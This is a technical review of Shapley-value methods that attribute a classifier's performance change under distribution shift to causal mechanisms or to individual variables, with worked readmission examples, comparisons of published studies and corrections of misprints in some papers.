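Both rows are correct calculations from the same data, but the shares of x have opposite signs. The first graph requires only one mechanism to change, while the second requires two to change together. If mechanisms change independently, this is some evidence for the first graph, but two mechanisms can change together by chance, and a single pair of datasets doesn't rule that out.

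According to Budhathoki and colleagues, algorithms that learn causal graphs from data can generally only narrow the possibilities to a class of graphs that fit equally well, unless one makes further assumptions about how the data arose. Domain knowledge or a randomised experiment can sometimes settle the remaining arrows. If the graph is still undetermined, each variable's share of the change is too. In the census study, the algorithm found which variables were connected, and the researchers chose the directions of the arrows.

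A shift in recorded data can likewise come from the variable itself or from how it was recorded. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less or because a failed join between database tables fills the activity columns with zeros. More people will cancel if they are listening less, but the failed join changes only the records.

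Leest and colleagues simulated a change in user behaviour and a failed join, and estimated the model's F1-score, which combines precision and recall, without using the new labels. Reweighting the old cases, which treats the shift as a change in the users, gave an error of 0.01 when behaviour had changed and 0.16 when the join had failed for half of the users. In the second case, assuming that the score had not changed gave a smaller error of 0.09. A graph can give actual and recorded activity separate nodes, but nobody observes actual activity directly, so the analyst needs information from the data pipeline, such as a log of failed joins.

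### Tests with known shifts

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on three datasets in which they had created the shifts. The graph given to the method matched the process that produced the data, so these tests evaluate the calculation and the estimation but assume that the graph is correct.

The first dataset is synthetic and has five variables. A background variable G predicts the label Y with 90% accuracy in the source. The input X₁ depends on Y, and the inputs X₂ and X₃ depend on both Y and G. Zhang and colleagues drew 20,000 source cases and trained a logistic regression on the three inputs, without G. The model had an accuracy of 0.871 and relied mostly on X₃ (coefficient 1.99, compared with 0.40 for X₁ and 0.38 for X₂), because X₃ reveals G and G predicts the label.

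They then created four kinds of target:

- When they changed only how Y depends on G, the method attributed the whole change in accuracy to that mechanism.
- When they changed only how X₃ depends on G, the method attributed the whole change to the mechanism of X₃.
- When they removed the link between Y and X₁ and also varied how Y depends on G, the method attributed the drop to the mechanism of Y. This is plausible, because the model made little use of X₁.
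- When they changed the mechanisms of both X₃ and Y, each received a substantial share.

The last setting has no correct division known in advance, so its result only confirms that the method found the two mechanisms that had changed. Dividing the divergence of the joint distribution on the same data gave terms whose sizes varied greatly when several mechanisms shifted, and these terms gave little information about accuracy.

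#### The same shift in two models

The second dataset, ColoredMNIST, contains handwritten digits in two colours. The label is 0 for digits up to 4 and 1 for the others, but a random 25% of labels are wrong. The colour matches the label in 85% of source images, so it predicts the label better than the digit's shape does. The graph has arrows from the label to the colour and from both to the image, so the three players are the label, the colour given the label, and the image given both.

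Zhang and colleagues trained one network to minimise average loss and another with GroupDRO, which minimises the loss on the group where the network does worst. The first network relied on colour. When the link between colour and label changed, its accuracy changed greatly, and the method attributed all of the change to the colour mechanism. The GroupDRO network had learned to ignore colour, so the method attributed almost nothing to the same shift. This network was sensitive to the digit's shape instead, so its accuracy dropped sharply when the proportion of wrong labels changed. The method thus distinguished two networks under the same shift, which a measure of drift cannot do.

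In this graph, the label causes the image, so additional wrong labels change p(image | label, colour) and the share goes to the image, even though most people would describe them as a problem with the labels. In the tumour study, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the image determines the label, so the same fault would have counted as a change in the label's mechanism.

#### Nine attributes of faces

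The third dataset is based on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the classifier predicts gender from the image alone. Zhang and colleagues trained a generator that produces faces with chosen attributes, such as glasses, a moustache or lipstick. The players in the Shapley calculation were nine yes-or-no attributes, including gender.

In each run, they picked between one and six mechanisms at random and changed one of the log odds in each by 1 to 2, up or down. An increase of this size raises a probability of 50% to between 73% and 88%. They generated 10,000 images and kept only runs in which accuracy changed by at least 1 percentage point. If they had shifted three mechanisms, for example, they took the three with the largest shares and counted how many of those they had shifted.

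The last column of the table is the result one would expect from picking the same number of mechanisms out of nine at random.

| Mechanisms shifted | Recovered by the method | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 11% |
| 2 | 72% | 22% |
| 3 | 90% | 33% |
| 4 | 85% | 44% |
| 5 | 93% | 56% |
| 6 | 91% | 67% |

The average is about 90%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to shifts that had no effect on accuracy. Such a shift should get a share near zero, so small estimation errors decide which mechanism takes its place in the ranking. This would also explain the perfect score in the first row, where only one mechanism shifted. Keeping only runs with a noticeable change in accuracy ensures that this shift affected accuracy. The high scores in the last rows are weaker evidence for the method because guessing also does well there. The test also uses the true number of shifted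 mechanisms, which an analyst with real data wouldn't know.

In a second CelebA experiment, Zhang and colleagues examined the sizes of the shares by changing how often men and women wear lipstick and how often people have their mouth slightly open, given their age group and whether they smile. Accuracy fell by up to 6%, and the method attributed most of the drop to lipstick. In the source data, the correlation with gender was −0.84 for lipstick and −0.04 for an open mouth. Lipstick was also slightly easier to detect from the network's features, so we would expect a classifier to rely on it more. This supports the ranking of the two shares but doesn't verify their exact values.

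### Later work on the same game

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from classification to outlining multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. The data come from 53 patients at four centres, with outlines by seven annotators. The two players are the distribution of the image given the scanner and the distribution of the outline given the image and the annotator. The performance measure is the Dice score, which compares the area the model marks with the area the annotator marks.

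When Gordaliza and colleagues tested a model against a different annotator, the annotation mechanism contributed 7.4% on average and the image mechanism 1.6%. When they tested it at a different centre, the image mechanism contributed 6.5% and the annotation mechanism 2.6%. In both experiments, the mechanism they meant to change contributed more. But the results varied widely, with a spread of 8.9 around the 7.4 and 9.1 around the 6.5, so the ranking may well differ in a single comparison. They suggest that the smaller contributions arose because annotators had worked on different cases or changed their habits over time, and they call for tests on synthetic data where each mechanism's true contribution is known.

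Other researchers use mechanism replacement to find the causes of changes in quantities other than a classifier's loss. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes graphs that cover the software around a model as well as the population. A failed job in the data pipeline then counts as a changed mechanism, just like a change in how users behave. The proposed method would use Shapley values to trace an alert first to a team, then to a component, and finally to the outside world if no internal fault explains it. The proposal is a research agenda and has not yet been evaluated.

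In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026), Zhou, Janzing and colleagues at Amazon compared the method of Budhathoki and colleagues with the accounting formulas that companies use to explain changes in revenue. These formulas multiply quantities such as units sold and average price, but ignore the effect of price on units sold. In simulations with the correct graph, the causal method ranked the causes correctly even when the causal links were weak. It was harder to use on real sales data, because comparing months with about 30 daily observations each gave unstable shares, and a graph of 34 variables took minutes to compute. The paper therefore adds causal links to the accounting formulas instead of estimating every mechanism in full.

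Their graphs come from people who know the business. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) describes a system that applies the same Shapley calculation to a graph learned from data. This saves the work of drawing one, but if the learning algorithm gets an arrow wrong, that changes which conditional distributions count as mechanisms, and therefore each variable's share.

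## Defining each variable's shift without a causal graph

Many analysts cannot draw a causal graph. For example, the inputs to the readmission model that Singh and colleagues studied include 16 diagnosis codes, and nobody knows for certain which of these conditions cause which others. The analyst still has to decide what population a coalition of switched variables defines. Without causal knowledge, one can only hypothesise such a population, as Singh and colleagues point out in an earlier version of their paper.

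Case 2 of the two-variable example is a good test of these hypotheses because only the age distribution changed. With mechanisms as players, age has a share of 7.8 points and kidney disease has zero. Definitions that don't use the causal graph produce different shares.

### Reweighting each variable separately

The simplest definition treats each variable separately. For each source case, the analyst takes the value of every switched variable and divides that value's proportion in the target by its proportion in the source. The product of these ratios is the case's importance weight, which determines how much the case counts when the sample is reweighted to represent another population.

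In case 2, patients over 75 are 3 times as common in the target as in the source, and younger patients are half as common. Patients with kidney disease are 1.89 times as common, and patients without it are 0.80 times as common. When both variables switch, a source patient over 75 with kidney disease gets a weight of 3 × 1.89 = 5.67.

| Patients | Source | Weight | Weighted proportion | Rescaled to 100% | Actual target |
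|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 72% | 0.40 | 29.0% | 24.7% | 36% |
| Over 75 only | 10% | 2.41 | 24.1% | 20.6% | 30% |
| Kidney disease only | 8% | 0.94 | 7.6% | 6.4% | 4% |
| Both | 10% | 5.67 | 56.7% | 48.3% | 30% |

The weights average 1.17 over the source, so the weighted proportions add up to 117%. Dividing them by 1.17 brings the total to 100% but leaves their relative sizes wrong, and the predicted error rate is 23.3% instead of 17.2%.

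Multiplying the ratios for age and kidney disease counts the same shift twice. Reweighting by age alone raises the prevalence of kidney disease to 34%, its level in the target, because older patients have the disease more often. The ratio for kidney disease then raises it to 55%. Multiplying the ratios is correct if the variables are independent in both datasets, but patients' characteristics rarely are.

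With the rescaled weights, the Shapley formula gives age 9.1 points and kidney disease 4.7. Before rounding, they add up to 13.9, but Δ is 7.8. The analyst can notice this error because the full coalition should reproduce the measured change. Scaling the shares down to sum to Δ would hide the error without correcting it.

### Letting the other variables follow

The double counting disappears if the switched variables take their joint distribution from the target and the remaining variables follow them as they did in the source:

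p_S(x) = p_target(x_S) × p_source(x_rest | x_S).

Here x_S stands for the variables in the coalition S and x_rest for the others. The full coalition now gives exactly the target's input distribution, so the shares add up to the total effect of the change in that distribution.

In case 2, switching age alone produces the target, as it did with the graph, and has a value of 7.8 points. Switching kidney disease alone produces a population in which 34% of patients have the disease. In the source, 56% of patients with kidney disease and 12% of those without it are over 75, and these proportions stay the same. The proportion over 75 therefore rises from 20% to 27%, and the error rate rises to 12.8%, which makes the value 3.4 points. Switching both variables has a value of 7.8 points again. The shares are

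- age: ½ × 7.8 + ½ × (7.8 − 3.4) = 6.1 points
- kidney disease: ½ × 3.4 + ½ × (7.8 − 7.8) = 1.7 points.

Kidney disease gets 1.7 points although its prevalence at each age hasn't changed. Its coalition describes a hospital where more patients have kidney disease and more patients are old. The two increase together because they are correlated in the source data, even though kidney disease doesn't make people older.

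No single graph corresponds to this definition. The coalition that contains only age treats kidney disease as an effect of age, and the one that contains only kidney disease does the reverse. A variable's share thus includes the part of the change that one could have predicted from its shift and the source's correlations. A hospital that took the 1.7 points as evidence of a new cause of kidney disease would look for a cause that doesn't exist.

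### Matching hospitals one factor at a time

*Explaining medical AI performance disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2021) defines coalitions by resampling. The paper studies models that detect pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and receive only the X-ray image as input. The players are "site factors" such as the patient's age or the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

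Wu and colleagues draw images from the target hospital so that a factor has the same distribution as at the source hospital, then measure how much of the lost performance returns. Each coalition yields a complete sample, so they can measure performance by the AUC, which cannot be computed for a single case.

For a coalition of several factors, they match the distributions one after another instead of matching the joint distribution. This can go wrong if each step resamples the previous step's result, as Case 2 shows. Matching age first returns the proportion over 75 to 20% and lowers the target's error rate from 17.2% to 9.4%. It also returns the prevalence of kidney disease to 18%, so matching that next changes nothing.

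Matching kidney disease first instead lowers the error rate to 12.5%, and then matching age lowers it to 8.0%. This is below the source's 9.4% because matching age also reduces the prevalence of kidney disease to 9.6%, which no longer matches the source's. The value of the full coalition therefore depends on the order of matching, but the Shapley formula assumes that each coalition has one value.

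Averaged over both orders, age accounts for 6.2 points and kidney disease for 2.3, for a total 0.7 points more than Δ. Wu and colleagues interpret such a difference as the effect of unmeasured factors. But here the data include every relevant variable, and the difference comes from the matching.

The table compares the four definitions in case 2.

| Definition of a partly shifted distribution | Age | Kidney disease | Sum of shares |
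|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms from the causal graph | 7.8 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| Product of single-variable ratios, rescaled | 9.1 | 4.7 | 13.9 |
| Remaining variables follow as in the source | 6.1 | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| Matching one factor after another | 6.2 | 2.3 | 8.5 |

#### Chest X-rays from three hospitals

Wu and colleagues used public datasets from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Stanford Health Care and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on the other two. All three datasets included the patient's age and sex, other findings on the image (comorbidities), the view, and the image's height-to-width ratio. The last column of the table is the sum of all the shares as a percentage of the gap.

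| Trained at | Tested at | Gap in AUC | Share of comorbidities | Share of view | Unexplained | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Stanford | 0.135 | 0.006 | 0.034 | 0.094 | 30% |
| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.147 | 0.028 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 60% |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.029 | 36% |
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 3% |
| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.051 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.034 | 31% |
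| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.059 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.058 | 2% |

The factors explained 27% of the gap on average and 60% at most. The view mattered only for the model trained at NIH. Age, sex and image shape never contributed more than 0.005. That is no larger than the standard error at which Wu and colleagues stopped sampling random orders, so these contributions may well be zero.

The unexplained part is large and could have several causes. Wu and colleagues mention missing records of race, socioeconomic status and imaging settings. They also note that the hospitals obtained their labels in different ways, and cite an informal estimate that up to 15% of Beth Israel's labels may be noisy. Matching patients' characteristics can't remove a difference in labelling, so some of the unexplained part may be concept shift.

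The paper defines the value of the empty coalition in two conflicting ways. The printed formula subtracts the score before matching from the score after it, which gives the empty coalition a value of 0. In the accompanying text, this value is the full gap between the hospitals. Only 0 fits the published results, in which the shares from NIH to Beth Israel add up to 0.088, the recovered part of the 0.147 gap. If the empty coalition had a value of 0.147, the shares would add up to 0.088 − 0.147 = −0.059. The printed pseudocode produces the same wrong total because it starts from the source hospital's score instead of the target hospital's.

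### Scoring a shift by how much it explains

Singh and colleagues accept that a hypothetical shift may be wrong, and they value a coalition by how well its shift reproduces the real one. They separate the inputs into baseline variables W and remaining inputs Z, as in their aggregate decomposition, and divide the effect of Z among single variables. For a subset s of Z, the hypothetical shift is

p_s(z | w) = p_target(z_s | w) × p_source(z_rest | z_s, w).

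This is again the definition in which the remaining variables follow, now applied among patients with the same baseline values. Let d(w) be the change in expected loss for patients with baseline w when all of Z switches to its target state, and d_s(w) the change under the hypothetical shift. The label relationship stays in its source state in both. The value of s is

v(s) = 1 − [average of (d_s(W) − d(W))²] / [average of d(W)²],

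with both averages taken over the target's patients. The value is 1 if the hypothetical shift reproduces the change in loss in every group of patients. It is 0 for the empty set, which predicts no change, and negative for a shift that predicts the changes worse than the empty set does. The formula resembles the R² of a regression.

A hypothetical example shows how this differs from a game in units of loss. Suppose W is age, Z consists of two variables, and only Z₁ has shifted, while Z₂ depends on Z₁ as before. Switching Z₁ then reproduces the full change. Switching Z₂ and letting Z₁ change with it produces a different population, in which the errors fall on different patients than they do under the actual shift.

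| Patients | Proportion in target | Change when both switch | Change when Z₁ switches | Change when Z₂ switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 40% | +5 points | +5 points | +20 points |
| Over 75 | 60% | +15 points | +15 points | +10 points |
| Average change | | +11 points | +11 points | +14 points |
| Value v(s) | | 100% | 100% | 28% |

If the average change is the value function, Z₁ gets ½ × 11 + ½ × (11 − 14) = 4 points and Z₂ gets 7, even though the shift did not change how Z₂ depends on Z₁. With v(s) as the value function, the shares are 86% for Z₁ and 14% for Z₂.

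#### A simulation in which one variable shifts

Singh and colleagues ran a simulation with the same structure, in which Z₂ depended on Z₁, and the label depended on W, Z₁ and Z₂. They shifted only the distribution of Z₁. Their method ranked Z₁ first, but three rival methods ranked Z₂ above Z₁. One tested each variable for a difference in means, which measures drift rather than loss. Another was an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, whose linear model did not fit the loss. The third was a Shapley game based on Wu and colleagues' proposal, in which a coalition's value is the change in average loss.

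The result supports the new value function, but the function's definition already guarantees this ranking if the estimates are accurate. The shift in Z₁ accounts for the whole shift, so Z₁ alone has a value of 1. The Shapley formula then gives Z₂ half of its own value, which can be a share of up to 50%. The method therefore ranks the two variables correctly but does not show that the mechanism of Z₂ is unchanged.

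By the same arithmetic, the loss-based game ranks Z₂ first only when switching Z₂ changes the average loss by more than the real shift did, as in the invented example. In case 2, switching kidney disease raises the error rate by 3.4 points, less than the 7.8 points from the real shift, so the loss-based game also ranks age first.

A further argument against loss-based values is less convincing. In an example in the appendix, Z₁ is normally distributed and its mean shifts, Z₂ is the absolute value of Z₁, and the model has an expected squared error of 1 when Z₁ is negative and 0 otherwise. With a mean of 0 in the source and 1 in the target, the average loss falls from 0.5 to 0.159. (The printed means, 1 and 2, don't match the printed losses.) Switching only Z₂ leaves the loss at 0.5. Singh and colleagues object that selecting the hypothesis with the higher loss would favor the false one, that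 only Z₂ shifted, over the true shift. It would, but the Shapley formula adds up signed changes, so it correctly gives Z₁ a share of −0.341 and Z₂ a share of zero.

#### What the percentages mean

Multiplying these shares by the drop in accuracy doesn't give points of accuracy, because a hypothetical shift that reproduces half the change in every group has a value of 1 − 0.5² = 75% rather than 50%. Unlike in a loss-based game, a variable has a positive share if its shift helps to explain the changes, whether the loss rose or fell.

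Squared differences have an advantage when changes cancel. If the shift raises the error rate by 10 percentage points in half of the target's patients and lowers it by 10 in the other half, the average change is zero, but v(s) is still well defined because it is undefined only when the loss changes in no group.

Baseline variables receive no individual shares, because the method uses them to form the groups. Singh and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest choosing baseline variables that cause the others, so the method still requires some causal knowledge. In case 2, using age as the baseline assigns all 7.8 points to age and none to kidney disease given age. Using kidney disease as the baseline assigns 3.4 points to kidney disease and 4.4 to age given kidney disease.

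Analysts who know nothing about the causal order can instead choose baseline variables across which they want the loss to remain stable, such as age or sex in a study of fairness. More baseline variables create more varied groups, making it easier to distinguish the candidate explanations, but they also make d(w) harder to estimate and may widen the confidence intervals for the shares.

### Dividing a change in how the label depends on the inputs

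Singh and colleagues use the same scoring rule to divide a concept shift among variables. Each group now contains patients with the same values of both W and Z, and d is the change in expected loss when the relationship between the variables and the label changes to that of the target domain. It is difficult to define a relationship that has changed with respect to only some of the variables.

An analyst might let the label depend on W and the variables in s, and ignore the rest. That definition would change the label relationship even if source and target had the same one, because it discards information about the patient. Singh and colleagues keep this information in a single number, the patient's risk in the source, q = p_source(y = 1 | w, z). The partly shifted relationship is

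p_s(y | w, z) = p_target(y | w, z_s, q).

The patient's new risk is the average risk in the target among patients who share that patient's baseline, variables in s and old risk. If the label relationship hasn't changed, the new risk equals the old one for every s. The idea comes from model recalibration, in which developers correct a model's predicted risks for a new population.

The two-variable example can illustrate the formula if the classifier predicts "no readmission" for everyone, so that each group's error rate is its readmission risk. In this version, the mix of patients is the same as in case 1, Z contains both age and kidney disease, and W is empty. The risk of patients with only kidney disease rises from 10% to 20%, and nothing else about the labels changes.

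Patients with only kidney disease (4% of the target) and patients who are only over 75 (6%) had the same old risk of 10%. The empty set cannot distinguish them, so it gives both groups the average new risk of 14%. Its value is

v(∅) = 1 − [4 × (4 − 10)² + 6 × (4 − 0)²] / [4 × 10²] = 1 − 240/400 = 40%.

Adding either age or kidney disease separates the two groups and raises the value to 100%. Each variable therefore gets a 30% share, and the remaining 40% is due to recalibration. Singh and colleagues record v(∅) separately for this reason.

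In case 3, recalibration would account for all 5.4 points of concept shift, leaving no share for either variable. Only patients with both conditions had an old risk of 40%, so q already identifies the group whose labels changed, and the empty set reproduces the change exactly. An analyst who sees small shares should therefore check v(∅) before concluding that nothing has changed.

A second simulation tests this part of the method. Singh and colleagues kept the inputs the same and changed the coefficients of the model that generates the labels. According to the main text, the coefficient of Z₃ changed the most, from 0.3 to 1.3, and their method ranked Z₃ first. A regression of the errors ranked Z₂ first, although Z₂'s coefficient stayed at 1. Singh and colleagues attribute this to a misspecified model. But the appendix lists different coefficients for the same comparison, so readers can't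 easily check the ranking.

### Readmissions and health insurance

Singh and colleagues had used an aggregate decomposition to trace two drops in accuracy to different kinds of shift, and they applied the method to both. In the readmission study, most of the drop among patients with heart failure came from a shift in the inputs. They used 4 demographic variables as the baseline and compared the 16 diagnosis codes.

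A test for differences in means flagged nearly every variable. The new method attributed the largest shares of the performance change to two diagnoses, "drug-induced or toxic-related condition" and "mental and substance use disorder in remission", and little or nothing to most others. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible. Substance use is a major cause of heart failure there, and more than 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients report current or past use.

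This agreement is encouraging, but the clinicians explained the result after seeing it, and no independent measurement of the true shares exists. The data were also insufficient to determine which of the two diagnoses matters more. The clinicians pointed out that the two often occur together. Because the method lets each diagnosis vary with the others as it does in the general population, it can assign a share of the performance change to one diagnosis when the shift began with a related one.

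In the insurance study, most of the drop in performance between Nebraska and Louisiana came from a change in how the label depends on the input variables. Singh and colleagues used sex, age and race as the baseline and compared 31 other variables. Annual income had by far the largest share, and the order of the remaining variables was unclear.

They suggest that the cost of living may differ between the states. The data only include people under 65 who earn less than $30,000 a year, so the result concerns differences within a low range of incomes. The result also doesn't show why a given income means something different in Louisiana. The states' rules for public insurance could have the same effect as the cost of living, and the dataset doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish them.

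### Changes in subgroups instead of variables

A variable such as income can shift in many ways, and a single share of the performance change for the whole variable doesn't show which incomes became more common. *ShapShift* uses more specific players, namely the yes-or-no questions that a decision tree applies in sequence to sort cases. Each player's state is the probability that the answer is yes for a case that reaches that question.

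In one example, a decision tree predicts whether a person has public health insurance, using US census data that mix several states. The average prediction rises by 0.06 from one mixture to another. The largest share of that rise, 0.042, is attributed to a fall from 78% to 29% in the proportion of disabled people who live in Alaska. An analyst learns much more from this than from a share for "state" or "disability".

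The players have to be conditional probabilities because these can change one at a time, whereas the proportions of whole subgroups must add up to 100%. In case 2, raising the proportion of patients with both conditions from 10% to 30% while leaving the other groups alone gives a total of 120%. The analyst would have to shrink the other groups, and the shares would depend on how this was done. *ShapShift* describes an example with proportional shrinking in which a subgroup gets a share of 0.017 although its proportion is 25% both before and after the shift.

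The order of the questions in the tree takes over the role of the causal graph. The game explains average predictions, but the error rates of case 2 can stand in for the predictions to show this. If the tree asks about age first, only the probability of being over 75 changes, and it gets all 7.8 points. If the tree asks about kidney disease first, all three probabilities change:

| Player | Source | Target | Share |
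|---|---|---|---|
| Has kidney disease | 18% | 34% | 4.0 points |
| Over 75, given kidney disease | 56% | 88% | 2.5 points |
| Over 75, given no kidney disease | 12% | 45% | 1.2 points |

The unrounded shares again add up to 7.8. Both trees describe the same patients and have the same four end groups, or leaves. A tree-growing algorithm chooses its questions by statistical criteria, so their order need not match the order of causes.

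#### The unexplained term

When the model is a single tree, the probabilities of the answers to its questions fully determine its average prediction. For other models, the average prediction within a leaf can also differ between source and target, because the leaf contains a different mix of cases. *ShapShift* adds one more player that switches all the leaf averages from source to target at once, and this player's share is the unexplained part of the change.

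For a model made of many trees, the method computes the shares for each tree and returns the tree with the smallest unexplained part. In a forest of 100 trees that predicts whether breast tumours are malignant, the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% of the shift, depending on the tree. For a neural network, the method grows a separate tree whose leaves have similar average predictions in both datasets. On a diabetes dataset, such a tree with 10 leaves left 8.1% of the shift unexplained, while a tree grown in the usual way to imitate the network left 73%.

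The researchers also tested 250 shifts between US states and years, using five prediction tasks and trees with 8 leaves. For every type of model, less than 6% of the shift remained unexplained on average. To check the shares, they reweighted the data to change one probability at a time and compared the resulting change in the average prediction with that probability's share. The median correlation was above 0.998. This confirms that the shares reflect the probabilities in the chosen tree, but not that the tree's splits are in the right order, because the reweighting uses the same tree. In case 2, both trees explain the whole shift, but one attributes all of it to age and the other attributes more than half to the prevalence of kidney disease.

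#### From predictions to loss

*ShapShift* explains predictions rather than performance, but its conclusion mentions that the method for neural networks could explain changes in the average of any numerical function of the data. The loss is such a function, but the paper doesn't test this extension.

The extension would need labels from both the source and the target. The analyst would then grow a tree whose leaves have similar average losses in both datasets. The analyst would also have to interpret the unexplained term differently, because a leaf's average loss can change if either the inputs or the labels within the leaf change, while its average prediction can change only if the inputs do.

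In case 3, a tree that splits on age and then kidney disease separates all four groups of patients. The Shapley formula then assigns 2.9 of the 20.4 points to the player for the leaf averages. These 2.9 points come from the changed labels, so it would be wrong to call them "unexplained". If the tree split only on age, this player's share would also include the effect of the rise in kidney disease among older patients, and the analyst couldn't tell the two effects apart.

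One solution is to let the tree split on the label after it has split on the inputs. The probability of readmission in each group would then be a separate player, and a change in it would count as concept shift in that group. The rule for growing the tree could also miss a change in the labels, because it favors leaves whose average loss is the same in both datasets. A leaf can meet this condition when an easier mix of patients cancels out the effect of the label change.

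## How the order of the shifts affects the shares

In performance attribution, "order" can mean the order in which players join a coalition or the order in which the analyst conditions variables on one another. The Shapley formula averages over only the first, because the second determines what the players are.

In case 2, for example, a *ShapShift* tree that splits on age first gives all 7.8 points to one shifted player, while a tree that splits on kidney disease first divides them among three. A reversed arrow in a causal graph therefore distorts the shares no matter how many joining orders the analyst averages over.

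From here on, the players are the mechanisms of the graph in which age affects kidney disease, and only the joining order varies.

### Case 1 in both orders

In case 1, the proportion of patients over 75 and the prevalence of kidney disease among them each rise by 40 percentage points. The error rate is 9.4% in the source, 17.2% if only age switches, 11.8% if only kidney disease given age switches, and 24.4% if both do.

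| Joining order | Age | Kidney disease given age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age first | 7.8 | 7.2 | 15.0 |
| Kidney disease first | 12.6 | 2.4 | 15.0 |
| Average of both (Shapley) | 10.2 | 4.8 | 15.0 |

On their own, the two shifts add 7.8 and 2.4 points. The remaining 4.8 points are the interaction, which for two players is

v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}).

Kidney disease raises an older patient's error rate by 30 points, from 10% to 40%. The 40-point rise in its prevalence among older patients therefore raises the overall error rate by 0.2 × 0.4 × 30 = 2.4 points when a fifth of patients are old, and by 0.6 × 0.4 × 30 = 7.2 points when three fifths are. The difference, 0.4 × 0.4 × 30 = 4.8 points, comes from the extra cases of kidney disease among the additional older patients, which occur only when both shifts do.

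Whichever shift joins second receives the whole interaction. Averaging over the two orders gives each shift half of it, so age gets 7.8 + 2.4 = 10.2 and kidney disease gets 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8. (Kidney disease's share equals the size of the interaction only by coincidence.)

The shifts can interact even if the two conditions don't reinforce each other in the loss. If patients with both conditions had an error rate of 15%, so that each condition added 5 points, the shifts would still interact, but by only 0.8 points.

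### A regression where the order matters more

For the linear model in which they compared changes in loss and divergence, Zhang and colleagues derive the shares by formula. Write σ² for the variance of x, μ₁ and μ₂ for its mean in source and target, θ₁ and θ₂ for the true slope, and φ for the model's coefficient. Switching only the distribution of x changes the average loss by

(θ₁ − φ)² (μ₂² − μ₁²),

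and switching only the distribution of y given x changes it by

(σ² + μ₁²) [(θ₂ − φ)² − (θ₁ − φ)²].

Averaging over both orders gives the shares:

- x: ½ (μ₂² − μ₁²) [(θ₁ − φ)² + (θ₂ − φ)²]
- y given x: [σ² + ½ (μ₁² + μ₂²)] [(θ₂ − φ)² − (θ₁ − φ)²].

Zhang and colleagues simulated this problem with μ₁ = 0, θ₁ = 1, σ² = 0.5 and φ = 0.9, and varied the two target values. With 10,000 cases from each side, their estimates matched the formulas, apart from noise in the importance weights. For μ₂ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.5, the average loss rises by 0.235:

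| Joining order | x | y given x | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x first | 0.010 | 0.225 | 0.235 |
| y given x first | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.235 |
| Average of both (Shapley) | 0.085 | 0.150 | 0.235 |

The input accounts for 4% of the increase if it shifts first and 68% if it shifts second. The model's slope of 0.9 is close to the source's slope of 1, so larger values of x add little error until the true slope drops to 0.5. The difference between the input's contributions in the two orders is the interaction, 0.150, which is almost two thirds of Δ.

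The paper's appendix misprints θ₁ as σ₁² in the formula for the value of switching x alone. Anyone who programs the formula with σ₁² as the variance of x will get incorrect shares of 0.160 and 0.075. The error is easy to miss because the shares still add up to 0.235.

### The case for weighting all orders equally

Banks have a similar problem when two runs of a loss forecast disagree, because the loans, the economic scenario and the models may all have changed. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes the usual solution, called a walk. The analyst replaces one input at a time, reruns the forecast, and assigns each change in the result to the input just replaced. These changes always add up to the total gap, but the order of replacement determines which input is assigned the interactions. In case 1, two teams using different orders could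 report 7.8 and 12.6 points for age without either making a mistake. Averaging an input's share over every possible walk gives its Shapley value, which doesn't depend on a choice of order.

One could instead agree on a fixed order, but existing conventions differ. Among the accounting formulas that Zhou and colleagues at Amazon examined, the one for revenue switches the price first, then values the change in units sold at the new price. The one for an average over subgroups switches the subgroups' proportions first, then applies the change in their rates to the new proportions. Case 1 could be written in either form.

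There may also be no single correct order. Zhou and colleagues at Amazon argue against weighting all orders equally, but they accept that two causes that are independent of each other have no unique causal order, so there are no true shares against which to check a method.

Evidence that averaging improves practical results is limited. *Explaining the "Why"*, a paper from Ant Group, tested it on 135 real faults at an online video service. The test used five systems that search for the cause of a fault, and replaced each system's method of scoring candidate causes with Shapley values. Two of the systems already used what amounts to a single order, in which the candidate joins last. Their F1-scores rose only from 0.104 to 0.120 and from 0.403 to 0.415, even with the best of three Shapley variants. Much larger gains, such as from 0.044 to 0.373, came in systems that had scored candidates by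 rules of thumb.

#### Swapping source and target

Another argument for equal weights concerns which population is treated as the source. Suppose a second analyst swaps the source and target in case 1 and asks why the classifier does 15.0 points better in the new target.

| Rule | Age | Kidney disease | Age, swapped | Kidney disease, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age always first | 7.8 | 7.2 | −12.6 | −2.4 |
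| Kidney disease always first | 12.6 | 2.4 | −7.8 | −7.2 |
| Shapley | 10.2 | 4.8 | −10.2 | −4.8 |

Reversing the direction of the shift changes only the signs of the Shapley shares, a property Zhang and colleagues call attribution symmetry. Under a fixed order, the size of age's contribution also changes, from 7.8 points in one direction to 12.6 in the other.

Their proof uses the fact that switching a coalition in one direction produces the same population as switching all the other players in the opposite direction. For example, an age-first walk back from the target passes through the population with an error rate of 11.8%, which is also the middle of the kidney-first walk from the source. Swapping source and target therefore reverses every order. The Shapley average gives each order and its reverse equal weight, so after the swap it uses the same steps with opposite signs. A fixed order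 uses different steps after the swap unless the analyst reverses it too.

This matters most in a comparison of two hospitals, because neither is the natural starting point. If the source is last year's data and the target is this year's, few people will want to swap them.
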